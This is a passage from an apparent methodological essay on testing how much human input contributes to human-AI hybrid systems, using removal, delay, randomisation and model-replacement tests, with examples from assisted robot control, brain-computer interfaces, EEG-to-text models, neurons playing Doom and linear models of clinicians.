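Yoneda and colleagues also tested 17 people, who each flew ten Lunar Lander flights with the copilot and ten without. They landed on the correct pad in 32.4% of flights with the copilot and 1.8% without it. The simulated pilot that did nothing reached 27.0% with the copilot's help. The 5-point gap between the people and the simulated pilot has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and more if flights by the same person tend to have similar results, so the people may have added nothing to the team's rate of correct landings.

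The comparison is only fair if the copilot's setting, *γ*, was the same in both cases. Yoneda and colleagues report *γ* = 0.4 for the simulated pilots but don't give a value for the human pilots. If the human pilots flew with a lower *γ*, the copilot was correcting them less, and 27.0% is the wrong baseline.

The people were clearly not idle, because with the copilot they crashed or flew out of bounds in 61.2% of flights, compared with 19.0% for the pilot that did nothing. If the settings were the same, people changed many flights, steering some towards the right pad and wrecking others, with little net effect on the success rate. Running the same copilot at the same setting with no human would have settled the question with very little effort, since it requires only software.

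Users' own impressions are a poor guide to how much they contribute. Those 17 users rated the copilot above unaided control on all five qualities in a questionnaire, including how responsive and collaborative it felt, though they may have contributed little to its success. In a second trial, 14 people used a real robot arm to place a disk on one of two posts. Their success rate rose from 89% to 100% with the copilot, but they rated it as less responsive than unaided control. Yoneda and colleagues suspect that strong corrections made users feel the system was ignoring them.

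### Blending people with robot foundation models

Each copilot above learned a single game or task. Newer systems combine the person with a robot foundation model, a large model trained on recordings of many robot tasks. The systems below use a vision-language-action model, which produces movements from camera images and an instruction in words.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, mix the two sets of commands with a simple average:

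movement = *α* × model's command + (1 − *α*) × person's command

Here *α* is the model's share of control, so it runs the opposite way from the *α* in the Lunar Lander experiment. If the person lets go of the controls, *α* becomes 1 and the model continues alone. While the person is steering, *α* follows one of three rules. It can be 0, so that the person overrides the model, or 0.5, for an equal blend. Under the third rule it depends on the angle *θ* between the two commands:

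*α* = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos *θ*))

When both push in the same direction, the model gets 99.75% of the control. When they push in opposite directions, the person gets 99.75%.

Fourteen people used the system in simulation, and thirteen of them also used it on a real arm, for tasks such as stacking cups. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Who controlled the robot | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
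| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Blend weighted by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Person overrides model | 65.5% | 77.4% |

In simulation, removing the person lowered performance by 36 to 67 points, depending only on the rule for combining the person's commands with the model's. Zhou and colleagues think the rule that weights both equally did badly in simulation because one task required the person to push steadily against the model, and opposite commands largely cancel out when averaged equally.

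They also report that people steered between 32% and 47% of the time. This measures effort rather than influence, because under the agreement rule a person who pushes exactly where the model was already going controls 0.25% of the movement, however long they push.

How much removing the person lowers performance also depends on how hard the tasks are for the AI. On CALVIN, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks which the model had been suitably trained for, the model alone completed 91.3% of the subtasks. With an expert user, under the agreement rule, it completed 94.9%, so removing the person lowered the completion rate by less than 4 percentage points. The user alone completed 47.4%, or 86.8% when given three times as long. In another test, Zhou and colleagues moved an object away from where it had been in the model's training. At distances of 15 centimetres or more, the model alone succeeded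 22.9% of the time and the equal blend 94.4%. A removal test therefore needs the same mix of easy and hard cases that the system handles in use, because a tester can make the person look vital or superfluous by choosing the cases.

In *Assistron*, Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 novices a picture of a tidied table and asked them to make a real table match it. The five jobs included putting a grape in a drawer and a pen in a cup. The novices told a robot in words what to do and could steer it with a joystick. The robot had no access to the picture.

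| Condition | Jobs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 96.3% | 306 seconds |
| Model with spoken instructions, no joystick | 13.7% | Always reached the 7-minute limit |
| Model, spoken instructions and joystick | 91.3% | 325 seconds |

Removing the joystick lowered performance by 78 points. People in the middle condition still told the robot what to do, so the experiment removed only one of the two forms of human input and did not compare the hybrid with a pure AI. Without the spoken instructions, the model would have had no information about the layout in the picture. The AI mainly saved effort, since people using the full system spoke or steered only 56.5% of the time.

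The middle condition also differs from the full system with nobody at the joystick. Just before Assistron picks up or lets go of something, it suspends the model's control of the gripper and hands over to the person. Without a person, it would probably stop at the first object, whereas the model in the middle condition could try the grasp itself and fail. The 78 points therefore apply to a system that does something different when nobody takes over.

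### A copilot for a brain-computer interface

A brain-computer interface turns brain signals into commands. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes one that uses a cap of electrodes instead of an implant. Software decoded the signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm, while an AI with a camera inferred what the user wanted to do and helped them do it. Three of the four participants had no impairment, and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down.

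In the cursor task, participants had to hit eight targets and stay on each for at least half a second. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that, with the copilot, the paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate and the others at 2.1 times theirs. An earlier abstract, released with the study's data as *Data* (2025), gives 4.3 for the paralysed participant. He also used the robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions, with a 93% success rate. He could not do this task without the copilot.

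None of these comparisons includes an AI-alone condition, with the copilot on and the brain signals cut, and neither UCLA's account nor the abstract mentions one. A factor of 3.9 is compatible with the copilot having performed the task almost entirely on its own.

There is some indirect evidence that the signals mattered. A copilot that picked one of eight targets at random would be right one time in eight. In the arm task, the blocks and their destinations were random, according to the abstract, so a copilot without brain signals should usually have put blocks in the wrong places. This assumes that the AI had no other way to get the right answer, such as a list of destinations stored in the experiment's software. A removal test would detect such a leak, because the arm would keep placing blocks correctly after the tester disconnected the cap.

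### The delay test

In a delay test, the human input reaches the system late. The tester records each decision and when the system makes it. If the system still decides on time, before the input arrives, it was not waiting for that input.

Suppose the tester delays everything the loan officer types or presses by ten minutes. The Idle hybrid issues all 1,000 decisions on time, and the Switch hybrid issues all 1,000 ten minutes late. The Predictable and Informed hybrids each issue 800 on time and 200 late. All four make the same decisions as before, because every input eventually arrives. The test shows which decisions wait for the officer's input, but not whether that input affects them, since a system may wait only for her permission to proceed.

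To test whether the person supplies judgement or only permission, the tester can resend the person's previous input instead of making the system wait. In the Switch hybrid, that input is another press of the confirm button, so all 1,000 decisions go out unchanged. In the Predictable and Informed hybrids, each applicant the system is unsure about gets the answer meant for the previous one. If the officer approves half of her 200 cases in no particular order, about 100 decisions change.

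A system that decides on time when the person's input is late may still use that input when it arrives promptly. Many systems have a time limit. If the lender gives the officer five minutes and then uses the AI's guess, a ten-minute delay in the officer's input delays no decision by more than five minutes, but it changes about 100 of them. The tester can find such a limit by starting with a short delay and lengthening it until decisions begin to change. The system may also be working from something the person sent earlier, like the drone that needed its pilot mainly at the start of the flight. Systems vary widely in how often they need their user. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, a 2026 editorial, describes designs that range from direct control by brain signals to ones where the user only names a goal.

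A tester can sometimes settle the question from ordinary logs, without running a test. If the time stamps show that a decision went out before the person's answer arrived, the answer cannot have affected it. This works only if the tester can trust the clock, and a firm that wants to hide that it ignores the person's answers has a reason to make its system wait a plausible number of seconds before sending each decision.

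Delays are harder to interpret when a person is steering, because people react to them. A driver whose car responds late may turn the wheel too far and then have to correct it. The car's path then gets worse partly because of the driver's reaction, and not only because the original commands were late. The laggy pilot in Lunar Lander avoided this problem because it was a program and did not change its strategy when its commands were late. Its result may therefore understate how much the same lag would harm a human pilot's performance.

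A system that needs only its user's permission to act can still give that user useful control. In a 2018 trial, *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control*, seven able-bodied people wore a motorised frame on one arm and used it to drink from a cup. The frame found the cup by camera and made each movement itself, but it waited for a brain signal or an eye movement before starting each of five stages: reaching, grasping, drinking, moving back and letting go. Users took 2.1 seconds on average to give the signal. In a delay test, the frame would presumably make the same movements, only later. The wearer still decided when the cup came to their mouth, and could keep it away by not giving the signal.

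## Randomising the human input

In a randomisation test, the human input still arrives on time and in the right format, but its content is unrelated to what the person meant. Because input always arrives, the system never uses the fallback that so strongly affected the results of the removal test. As before, the tester counts the decisions that change.

### Three kinds of substitute

The tester can replace the person's input with noise, such as a coin flip instead of a yes or no, or random numbers instead of a brain signal. The tester can also shuffle the person's real inputs between cases, so that, for example, the answer meant for one applicant goes to another. A third option is to have a different person supply the inputs for the same cases.

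| Substitute | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | The format and timing of the input | Everything else, including how often the person says yes |
| Same person's inputs, shuffled | The person's usual mix of answers, or the usual look of the signal | The link between each input and its case |
| Another person's inputs, same cases | Whatever any competent person would have answered | What only this person knows or prefers |

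Shifting a continuous signal in time works much like shuffling. *Brain-to-text*, a 2015 study that decoded speech from electrodes on the surface of the brain, shifted its training recordings by half their length and left the words in place. The shifted data still had the typical properties of brain activity but no longer matched the words. A decoder trained on it therefore showed how well the system's dictionary and language model could do without any information from the brain.

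We again assume that the person in each of the four invented hybrids approves half of her 200 unsure cases. For the confirm button, heads means a press and tails means no press.

| Substitute | Idle | Switch | Predictable | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 | 500 withheld | 100 | 100 |
| Shuffled inputs | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The coin flip stops half of the Switch hybrid's decisions, but shuffling stops none because it replaces one press with another, as resending did in the delay test. Shuffling can therefore expose the Switch hybrid without the tester choosing a fallback. Neither substitute distinguishes the Predictable hybrid from the Informed one. The figures of 100 are averages. A single run of 200 coin flips will usually change between 86 and 114 decisions, so the tester should repeat the randomisation several times.

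The two substitutes agree on 100 only because the person approves half of her cases. If she approves a share *q*, a coin flip still changes half of her decisions, whatever *q* is. Shuffling changes a decision when an approval lands on a case she rejected or the reverse, so

share of her decisions changed by shuffling ≈ 2*q*(1 − *q*)

If an officer approves 95% of her 200 cases, replacing her decisions with coin flips would change about 100 of them, but shuffling them among the cases would change only 19. Most of those 100 changes happen because coin flips raise the rejection rate from 5% to 50%. They reveal little about whether she can tell one applicant from another, so shuffling is the better default.

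Using another person's answers can roughly distinguish the last two hybrids. In the Predictable hybrid, a colleague who works from the same files would probably agree with the officer on nearly all of her 200 cases. In the Informed hybrid, a colleague who had not phoned the employers would disagree with her on many. Using a model trained to imitate the officer makes the comparison more systematic. The method works less well for brain signals because engineers usually calibrate a decoder to one person's brain and electrodes, so a second person's signals might fail for reasons unrelated to what either person wanted.

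### Noise can do damage of its own

Yoneda and colleagues paired their copilot with two simulated pilots that didn't know the goal, one that did nothing and one that sent random commands. In Lunar Lander, the two did about equally well, landing on the correct pad in 27.0% of assisted flights with the idle pilot and 25.0% with the random one. In the block-pushing task, which had a limit of 100 steps, their results were very different.

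| Pilot, with copilot | Correct zone | Wrong zone | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 40.7% | 52.7% | 6.7% |
| Random commands | 16.3% | 15.7% | 68.0% |

The expert pilot's contribution, which was 54 percentage points when measured against the idle pilot, is 78 points against the random one.

Most of the extra 24 points are unrelated to knowing the goal. Among the runs that reached either zone, the block went to the correct one 44% of the time with the idle pilot and 51% with the random pilot, so the copilot picked a zone roughly by chance in both conditions. The random commands mainly stopped it from reaching a zone in time. The copilot's setting in this task (*γ* = 0.2, against 0.4 in Lunar Lander) kept more of each pilot's command, which may be why noise did so much more harm here than in Lunar Lander.

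A tester who wants to measure how much the pilot's information contributes should therefore avoid a substitute that interferes with the AI. Comparing two or three substitutes is an easy way to check for this. If they give similar results, the loss probably comes from the missing information. If one is far worse than the others, it is probably causing some of the loss itself.

Shuffling would have had a different flaw in this task. The expert always aimed for the same zone, so commands taken from another run would still have pushed towards it, even though they were chosen for a different starting position. Shuffling can't remove information that is the same in every case. If a person's only contribution is a constant preference, such as a policy of refusing loans to casinos, the tester has to use inputs from someone with a different preference.

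### Turning brain signals into text

Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several research groups have built systems that turn EEG into written sentences to help people who cannot speak. In a typical system, an encoder converts the brain signals into input for a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text, and the language model writes the sentence.

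*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether brain signals made any difference to the models' output. It used public recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. For each word a reader looked at, the recordings gave 840 numbers describing the strength of the brain's rhythms. The researchers trained some versions of three language models (BART, PEGASUS and T5) on these numbers and others on random numbers, then tested each version on both.

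The table shows the results for two of them on one set of reading tasks. The score, BLEU-1, is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also appear in the true sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | BART | T5 | BART, shown the true words | T5, shown the true words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.7 | 16.6 | 39.3 | 43.5 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.9 | 15.4 | 39.3 | 43.5 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.1 | 16.0 | 39.7 | 43.5 |
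| Noise | Noise | 14.2 | 15.5 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

BART did slightly better when it had never received any brain signals. The second row is a randomisation test on a frozen system, because the model learned from EEG and then received noise. The last row is the AI-alone arm, which shows how well the system can do if it never has a human input to learn from.

The last two columns show how earlier work had arrived at much higher scores. Language models write one word at a time, each based on the words before it. In teacher forcing, the model is given the true preceding words instead of its own, so it only has to predict the next one. This is a normal way to train such models, but the earlier system that Jo and colleagues re-examined had also used it in testing, which raised the scores by a factor of between 2.6 and 4.6. A patient who is trying to communicate can't supply the true words in advance,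 so the higher scores don't measure how well the system would work in use.

When the language model isn't given the true words, it writes a fluent sentence of a kind common in its training data. One reader saw a review that called a film neither particularly good nor monstrous. From the EEG, the system wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." From noise, it wrote a sentence about a man's degree in political science. Common words such as "the" and "of" will match some words in almost any true sentence, so a system with no information about the content can still score 14. With teacher forcing, EEG and noise produced identical outputs for that review.

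T5 is a possible exception. After training on EEG, it scored about a point higher on EEG than on noise, both here and on a second set of reading tasks (16.8 against 15.7). The EEG might have supplied a little real information, or the model might have scored lower on noise only because it had not been trained on it. T5 trained and tested on EEG also scored higher than T5 trained and tested on noise, by 1.1 points on one set of tasks and 0.5 on the other, but Jo and colleagues give no margins of error.

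The journal version, *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (*Scientific Reports*, December 2025), reached the same conclusion, that many of these models do as well on noise as on EEG, or better. Someone who used such a system to speak would be in the same position as the person in the Idle hybrid. Listeners would hear grammatical sentences, but none of the content would come from the speaker.

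These results apply to particular models and don't rule out that EEG contains information about language. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-CLIPLM*, suggest that EEG carries a compressed version of the meaning, from which whole sentences may not be recoverable. Easier tasks also provide some positive evidence. In *Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing*, models received both a text and a reader's EEG. Adding EEG often helped them judge whether the text was positive or negative, while adding noise nearly always made them worse than having the text alone.

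As that last result suggests, a signal can beat a noise baseline and still be useless. Suppose a model gets 80% of texts right from the text alone, 74% with added noise and 78% with added EEG. The EEG beats the noise by 4 points, but the model does better without it. A tester should also run the system without the input, if possible.

### The neurons that played Doom

In February 2026, the Australian company Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human nerve cells playing Doom, a shooting game from 1993. The company grows the cells from stem cells and keeps them alive on a chip called the CL1, which can stimulate them and record their activity. They count as human input under the definition used here because they are living tissue, although no person intends anything by their signals.

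According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, an independent researcher, Sean Cole, built the system at a hackathon by combining the cells with a standard learning algorithm. The documentation of the project, DOOM Neuron, describes a loop that runs about ten times a second:

1. An encoder, which is ordinary software, takes in the state of the game, such as the player's health and the positions of enemies, and converts it into electrical pulses of varying frequency and strength.
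2. The pulses stimulate the cells, which respond by firing. Each firing of a cell is called a spike.
3. The chip counts the spikes in each of eight groups of electrodes.
4. A decoder, also software, turns the eight counts into one of 54 actions, such as moving forward while shooting.

The algorithm adjusts both the encoder and the decoder to earn more reward in the game. The cells also get further pulses as feedback after good and bad events.

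Because two parts of the software learn, it is hard to tell whether the cells are learning anything. Cole wrote that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head" (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*), meaning that it may learn by itself what to do. He therefore included two ablation modes. Zero mode replaces every spike count with 0, and random mode replaces each with a random number between 0 and 1. DOOM Neuron reports that learning stopped completely in both modes.

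In zero mode, it could hardly have done anything else. The decoder used in the video gives each action a score, which is a weighted sum of the eight spike counts with no constant term:

score of action *a* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₈*s*₈

If every count *s* is 0, every score is 0 and all 54 actions are equally likely, whatever weights *w* the decoder has learned. Random mode is more informative because random numbers that average 0.5 can serve as the missing constant term. The decoder could then learn to favour certain actions, though it could not react to the game.

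Even with living cells, a difference between intact and random spikes would show only that information reaches the decoder through the cells, so a copper wire in their place would also pass this test. The encoder can see the game, so it could learn which move to make and send that move through the cells to the decoder. In response to this objection, the documentation cites tests in which the reward kept rising with the encoder's weights frozen. That rules out learning by the encoder in those tests, but the decoder might still have been learning unless it was frozen too.

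### A rerun without living cells

In March 2026 the magazine *R&D World* ran the project's code to test whether the software alone was responsible for the agent's performance. *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026) describes 451 episodes of the game on a rented processor, using 15 random seeds (starting points for the program's random choices), and another 150 on a laptop. The lowest possible score was about −1,000, and Buntz counted an episode as a breakthrough if it scored above −600. The agent never killed an enemy, so a better score mostly meant surviving longer.

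| Input to the decoder | Episodes above −600 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 27% | −100 |
| Random | 7% | −330 |
| Zero | 8% | −380 |

Buntz concluded that the decoder was not playing by itself, because performance fell without a structured signal. That conclusion is doubtful, though Buntz was right to add that only a test with a live dish could show whether neurons were learning. The runs used no cells, so the "intact" spikes must have come from a simulator. According to Cortical Labs' *Simulator-Only Components*, the company's simulator generates random spikes unless the user supplies a recording or some other source. Cortical Labs specified that the random data in an early version followed a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. Buntz doesn't state which source the runs used, so the "intact" spikes may have been random.

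If the experiment used the default, the intact arm was also noise. In that case, none of the three arms gave the decoder any information about the game, and the gap between 27% and 7% can't show that such information matters.

The gap may come from the scale of the numbers. Simulated spikes arrive as whole-number counts, while random mode supplies fractions between 0 and 1. The decoder multiplies its weights by these numbers, so the same adjustment to a weight changes the scores more when the inputs are larger. If the simulated counts averaged 2, for example, each adjustment would move the scores four times as far as in random mode, where the average is 0.5. The decoder could then settle sooner on a fixed pattern of play that keeps the player alive, such as staying in a corner. The zero arm fits this explanation. The project's default decoder would choose actions completely at random in that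 arm, so 8% is roughly what random play achieves, and the decoder in random mode had apparently learned nothing by the end of its ten episodes.

Chance is another possible explanation. Each seed ran for about ten episodes per mode, which gives about 150 episodes in each arm. If the episodes were independent, a 20-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But Buntz reports that some seeds improved quickly while others stayed flat throughout, so the effective sample is closer to 15 seeds than to 150 episodes.

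The rerun was missing the arm with living cells. It also needed noise on the same scale as the intact signal, which is easy to produce by recording the intact spike counts and replaying them in shuffled order. If performance with shuffled counts matched the intact arm's 27%, the gap would have come from scale or rhythm. This check needs no cells and would have required no more resources than the random arm.

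### A later test on living cells

Three months after the video, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, reported experiments with 26 living cultures on the same CL1 hardware. The task was much simpler than Doom. An agent searched a six-by-six grid for food, using a sensor that showed whether the smell was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right.

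This design removes the problem of software that learns. The encoder stimulated the middle of the chip at a frequency that depended on the sensor, and the decoder chose the action whose region of the chip was most active compared with its usual level. Neither changed during a trial, so any improvement within one had to come from the cells or chance. The team tried about 1,300 combinations of settings over 4,000 hours.

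They measured how often the action matched the correct one for the sensor reading, which would happen 33% of the time by chance. With the best 1% of settings, agreement rose from 39% in the first of five episodes to 53% in the last. The team compared this with two controls. In one, the chip held the nutrient fluid but no cells, and agreement stayed between 7% and 10%. In the other, they took the recordings from the best settings and reassigned the three regions to different actions. Average agreement under the five wrong assignments fell from 32% to 29%.

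The second control looks like a shuffle, but its result follows from arithmetic. There are six ways to assign three regions to three actions. Whichever region was most active, exactly two of the six assignments turn it into the correct action. The six agreement rates therefore always add up to 2, and if the true assignment has agreement *A*, the other five must average

(2 − *A*) / 5

With *A* = 0.528 this gives 0.294, the figure the paper reports for the last episode. The control had to stay near a third and fall as *A* rose, even if the recordings had been pure noise.

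This matters because the team chose the recordings for their high scores. Among many trials, some will score well by luck, and that luck will disappear under any other assignment. A fair test would choose the best settings from one set of trials and measure agreement in new ones. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues do report that the best settings also produced learning in different cultures in later sessions, which is better evidence against luck than the reassigned recordings.

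The control without cells, which resembles zero mode in the Doom project, shows that the electronics cannot do the task when there is almost nothing to count. But agreement so far below 33% suggests that the decoder was stuck on a few actions, and a random player would have beaten it. A more useful baseline replayed the spontaneous activity of real cultures, which has the scale and rhythm of living cells but no connection with the game. The best cultures scored 3.6 times as high as this baseline in one long episode and 5.6 times as high over five short ones. Selecting the best settings may have inflated both ratios, but this comparison is the closest one here to a proper randomisation test on living cells.

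### Recording the intention before randomising it

An ordinary randomisation test discards the person's answer, whereas counterfactual randomisation records what the person intended before randomising what the system receives. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) includes it among the methods for decision-makers who can consider their own first intention before they act.

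Their framework sorts questions about causes into three levels. The lowest concerns what we see, such as how often approved borrowers repay. The next concerns what happens if we intervene, for example by approving everyone. The highest concerns what would have happened if someone had acted differently, such as whether the applicants an officer wanted to reject would have repaid. Ordinary experiments usually can't answer questions at that level, because once the officer has acted, we can't observe the alternative. We can answer this one by recording her intention and then overriding it at random.

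Suppose the officer in the Informed hybrid types her answer for each of 200 unsure cases, intending to approve 100 and reject 100. The system logs each answer but uses a coin flip as its input instead, so about half of each group gets a loan.

| Officer's intention | Cases | Approved by coin flip | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 100 | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Reject | 100 | 50 | 20 (40%) |

Without the record of her intentions, the tester would know only that 65 of 100 approved borrowers repaid. The record shows that she can tell good applicants from bad ones. Because the coin chose who got a loan, the 50 approved applicants in each row can represent all 100. If the system had followed her, it would have decided correctly for 90% of those she wanted to approve and 60% of those she wanted to reject, or 75% overall. Approving everyone would have been correct for 65%, so her judgement improves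 accuracy on these cases by about 10 percentage points.

This also avoids the problem of missing outcomes in lending, because some applicants whom the officer would have rejected do get loans. But with only 50 such loans, the 40% repayment rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the lender loses money on the 30 that go bad. The lender can reduce this cost by overriding only a small share of answers, such as one in twenty, and giving those cases more weight in the analysis, but the trial then has to run longer.

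The method also separates what a person knows from whether the system uses it. In the Idle hybrid, the coin flips don't change any decisions, so the person has no influence. But if the borrowers she would have approved repay more often than the other borrowers the AI approved, she knows something useful that the system doesn't use. In the Switch hybrid, her recorded intention is the same every time, so it can't distinguish between applicants.

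Counterfactual randomisation works best when people state their intention before anything happens, as with a typed answer. With a brain implant, the tester sees only the decoder's output. If the decoder relies heavily on a language model, the recorded "intention" may come largely from the AI, as it did in the EEG-to-text systems. In steering, drivers react to what the car does, so the tester can use only the intention recorded just before each override and has to let the driver regain control before the next one.

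## Replacing the human with a model of that human

In a replacement test, a model trained to imitate the person supplies input in the person's place, and the tester counts the decisions that change. Unlike removal and randomisation, which take away everything the person contributes, replacement takes away only the part that the model can't reproduce.

| Substitute for the person's input | Idle | Switch | Predictable | Informed |
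|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own inputs, shuffled | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A model of the person | 0 | 0 | 5 | 80 |

The Idle hybrid's decisions don't depend on the model, just as they didn't depend on the person. In the Switch hybrid, the model learns to press the confirm button every time, so no decisions change. In the other two hybrids, the decisions that change are those where the model's answer differs from the officer's. Of the four tests, only replacement clearly separates these two hybrids, although borrowing a colleague's answers, as in the last section, separates them roughly.

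A low count doesn't show that the human input has no effect. Judged by replacement alone, the Predictable hybrid looks almost idle, yet shuffling the officer's answers changes 100 of its decisions. The system depends on her answers, but a program could supply nearly all of them. A tester has to run both tests to find this out. (Whether an answer that a program could have supplied should count under a rule favouring hybrids is a question for a later section.)

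### Building and running the model

The tester starts with the officer's past cases and pairs each answer with the information on file when she gave it. The information given to the model determines what the test measures. To find out whether the officer adds anything to what the AI could work out, the tester should give the model exactly the information the AI has. If the model also received notes on her phone calls, it would reproduce many more of her answers in the Informed hybrid, but only because she had already made the calls.

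The file must not reveal the officer's decision. If it includes the date on which the lender posted a contract, the model can learn that applications with a date were approved. The officer would then look perfectly predictable, even if they relied on inside knowledge.

Next, the tester checks the model on held-out cases, which were not used in training, because a flexible model can memorise the answers it trained on. The most recent cases are the best ones to hold out, since the model will have to imitate the officer as she is now. The tester then compares the model's score with two baselines. The first is a program that always gives the officer's most common answer. If she approves 95% of applicants, that program agrees with her 95% of the time without using any other information about her, which is one reason for the entropy measures in a later section. The second is a model trained on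 her colleagues' answers. If it predicts her answers as well as her own model does, she is giving the answers that any officer would give.

The tester then freezes the model, cuts off every route from the officer to the system, and runs the model in her place. The tester compares the decisions and, where possible, their results with those of the intact hybrid. In steering, the model's errors can build up, so a model that predicts a driver's next movement well may still steer the car off the road after a minute.

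The comparison of results matters because a copy of a person can do better than the person.

### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

Psychologists had been building models of individual experts for about a decade when Goldberg (1970) published *Man Versus Model of Man*. He reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had each read the personality profiles of 861 psychiatric patients. Each profile consisted of 11 scores from a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Every patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Without knowing the diagnosis, each psychologist rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

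Goldberg fitted a linear model to each clinician:

predicted rating = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₁*x*₁₁

Here the *x*'s are the patient's scores and the *w*'s are weights chosen to match that clinician's ratings as closely as possible. The fitting did not use the true diagnoses, so the model could learn about psychosis only from the clinician. The model also seemed too simple, because clinicians believed that the meaning of one score depended heavily on the others, and a weighted sum ignores these interactions.

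Of the 29 models, 25 (86%) predicted the diagnoses better than the clinicians they imitated, though by small margins. The table shows how strongly several predictors correlated with the diagnosis, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Predictor | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| A simple formula that adds and subtracts five of the scores | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
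| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |

The models also won most comparisons on new cases. When Goldberg built them from half of the patients and tested them on the other half, they again won 86% of the comparisons. When he built them from only a tenth of the patients, they won 72%.

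A model can be more accurate than a clinician without agreeing with them very closely. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with the model's. Suppose a clinic labelled the higher-rated half of the patients psychotic. If the ratings follow a bell curve, replacing the clinician with the model would change about 22% of the labels but raise accuracy only from about 61% to 63%. A tester who looked only at the decision change rate would conclude that the clinician was hard to replace, while one who looked only at accuracy would conclude the opposite.

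### Why a copy can beat the original

A tired or distracted clinician may rate the same profile differently on different days, and these random errors make the ratings less accurate. Fitting a model to hundreds of ratings averages out the errors and leaves the clinician's usual way of weighing the scores, which the model then applies consistently.

The model also loses something, because not every departure from a person's usual rule is an error. The lens model equation, which Goldberg took from earlier work on judgement, shows both effects:

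*r* = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *r* | The person's accuracy, measured as the correlation between their judgements and the truth |
| *R*ₑ | How well the best linear model of the truth predicts it from the available cues, such as test scores |
| *R*ₛ | How well a linear model of the person predicts the person's judgements from the same cues |
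| *G* | The correlation between the predictions of those two models, which is high if the person weighs the cues properly |
| *C* | The correlation between what the two models fail to predict, which is positive if the person's departures from their own model tend to be in the right direction |

A linear model of a person predicts its own outputs perfectly, so its *R*ₛ is 1 and the second term of the equation is zero. Its accuracy is therefore *G* · *R*ₑ.

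For a person with *G* = 0.9, *R*ₑ = 0.6 and *R*ₛ = 0.8, the model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The person's accuracy is 0.54 × 0.8 = 0.432 from the first half of the equation, plus *C* × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48*C*, from the second half.

| *C* | Person | Model | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.432 + 0.048 = 0.48 | 0.54 | Model |
| 0.3 | 0.432 + 0.144 = 0.576 | 0.54 | Person |

The two are equal when *C* is 0.225. If *C* is zero, the person's departures from the model are useless and the model always predicts better, provided the person's weighting of the cues has some validity. A high *C* means that the departures reflect valid judgement that the model misses. The person might have noticed that two scores matter only in combination, or might know something that isn't among the cues.

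For Goldberg's typical clinician, *C* was 0.08. Inconsistency lowered the clinician's correlation by about 0.07 and valid departures from the model raised it by about 0.05, which accounts for most of the gap between the clinician's 0.28 and the model's 0.31. But the patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and in one group of 181 patients *C* was 0.19. In that group, the typical clinician's correlation was 0.20 and the model's was 0.13, and about half of the clinician's accuracy came from the part of the equation that the model lacks.

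The pooled ratings support the consistency explanation. Averaging 29 people's ratings removes most of their random error, so a model should have little left to remove. As expected, modelling the average didn't improve accuracy, which fell from 0.35 to 0.33.

Goldberg's clinicians had the same 11 scores as their models and nothing else, so *C* could come only from a subtler reading of those scores. They resemble the officer in the Predictable hybrid, who works from the same file as the AI. The clinicians could not do the equivalent of phoning an employer, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model would compare with the officer in the Informed hybrid.

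### Later models of experts and judges

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies that compared people's judgments with those of linear models of the same people. ("Bootstrapping" here means replacing a judge with a model of that judge.) The models were more accurate overall, and their advantage did not clearly differ between experts and novices or between fields such as medicine and business. It was larger when accuracy was measured against an objective outcome than against a test score or somebody's opinion.

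Results varied widely between studies. The table gives the model's correlation with the truth minus the person's, so a negative number means the person did better.

| People and task | Model minus person |
|---|---|
| 3 loan officers judging whether large firms could repay | +0.09 |
| 9 physicians estimating the chance of coronary artery disease | +0.07 |
| 43 loan officers predicting bankruptcy | +0.03 |
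| 40 general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant | −0.05 |
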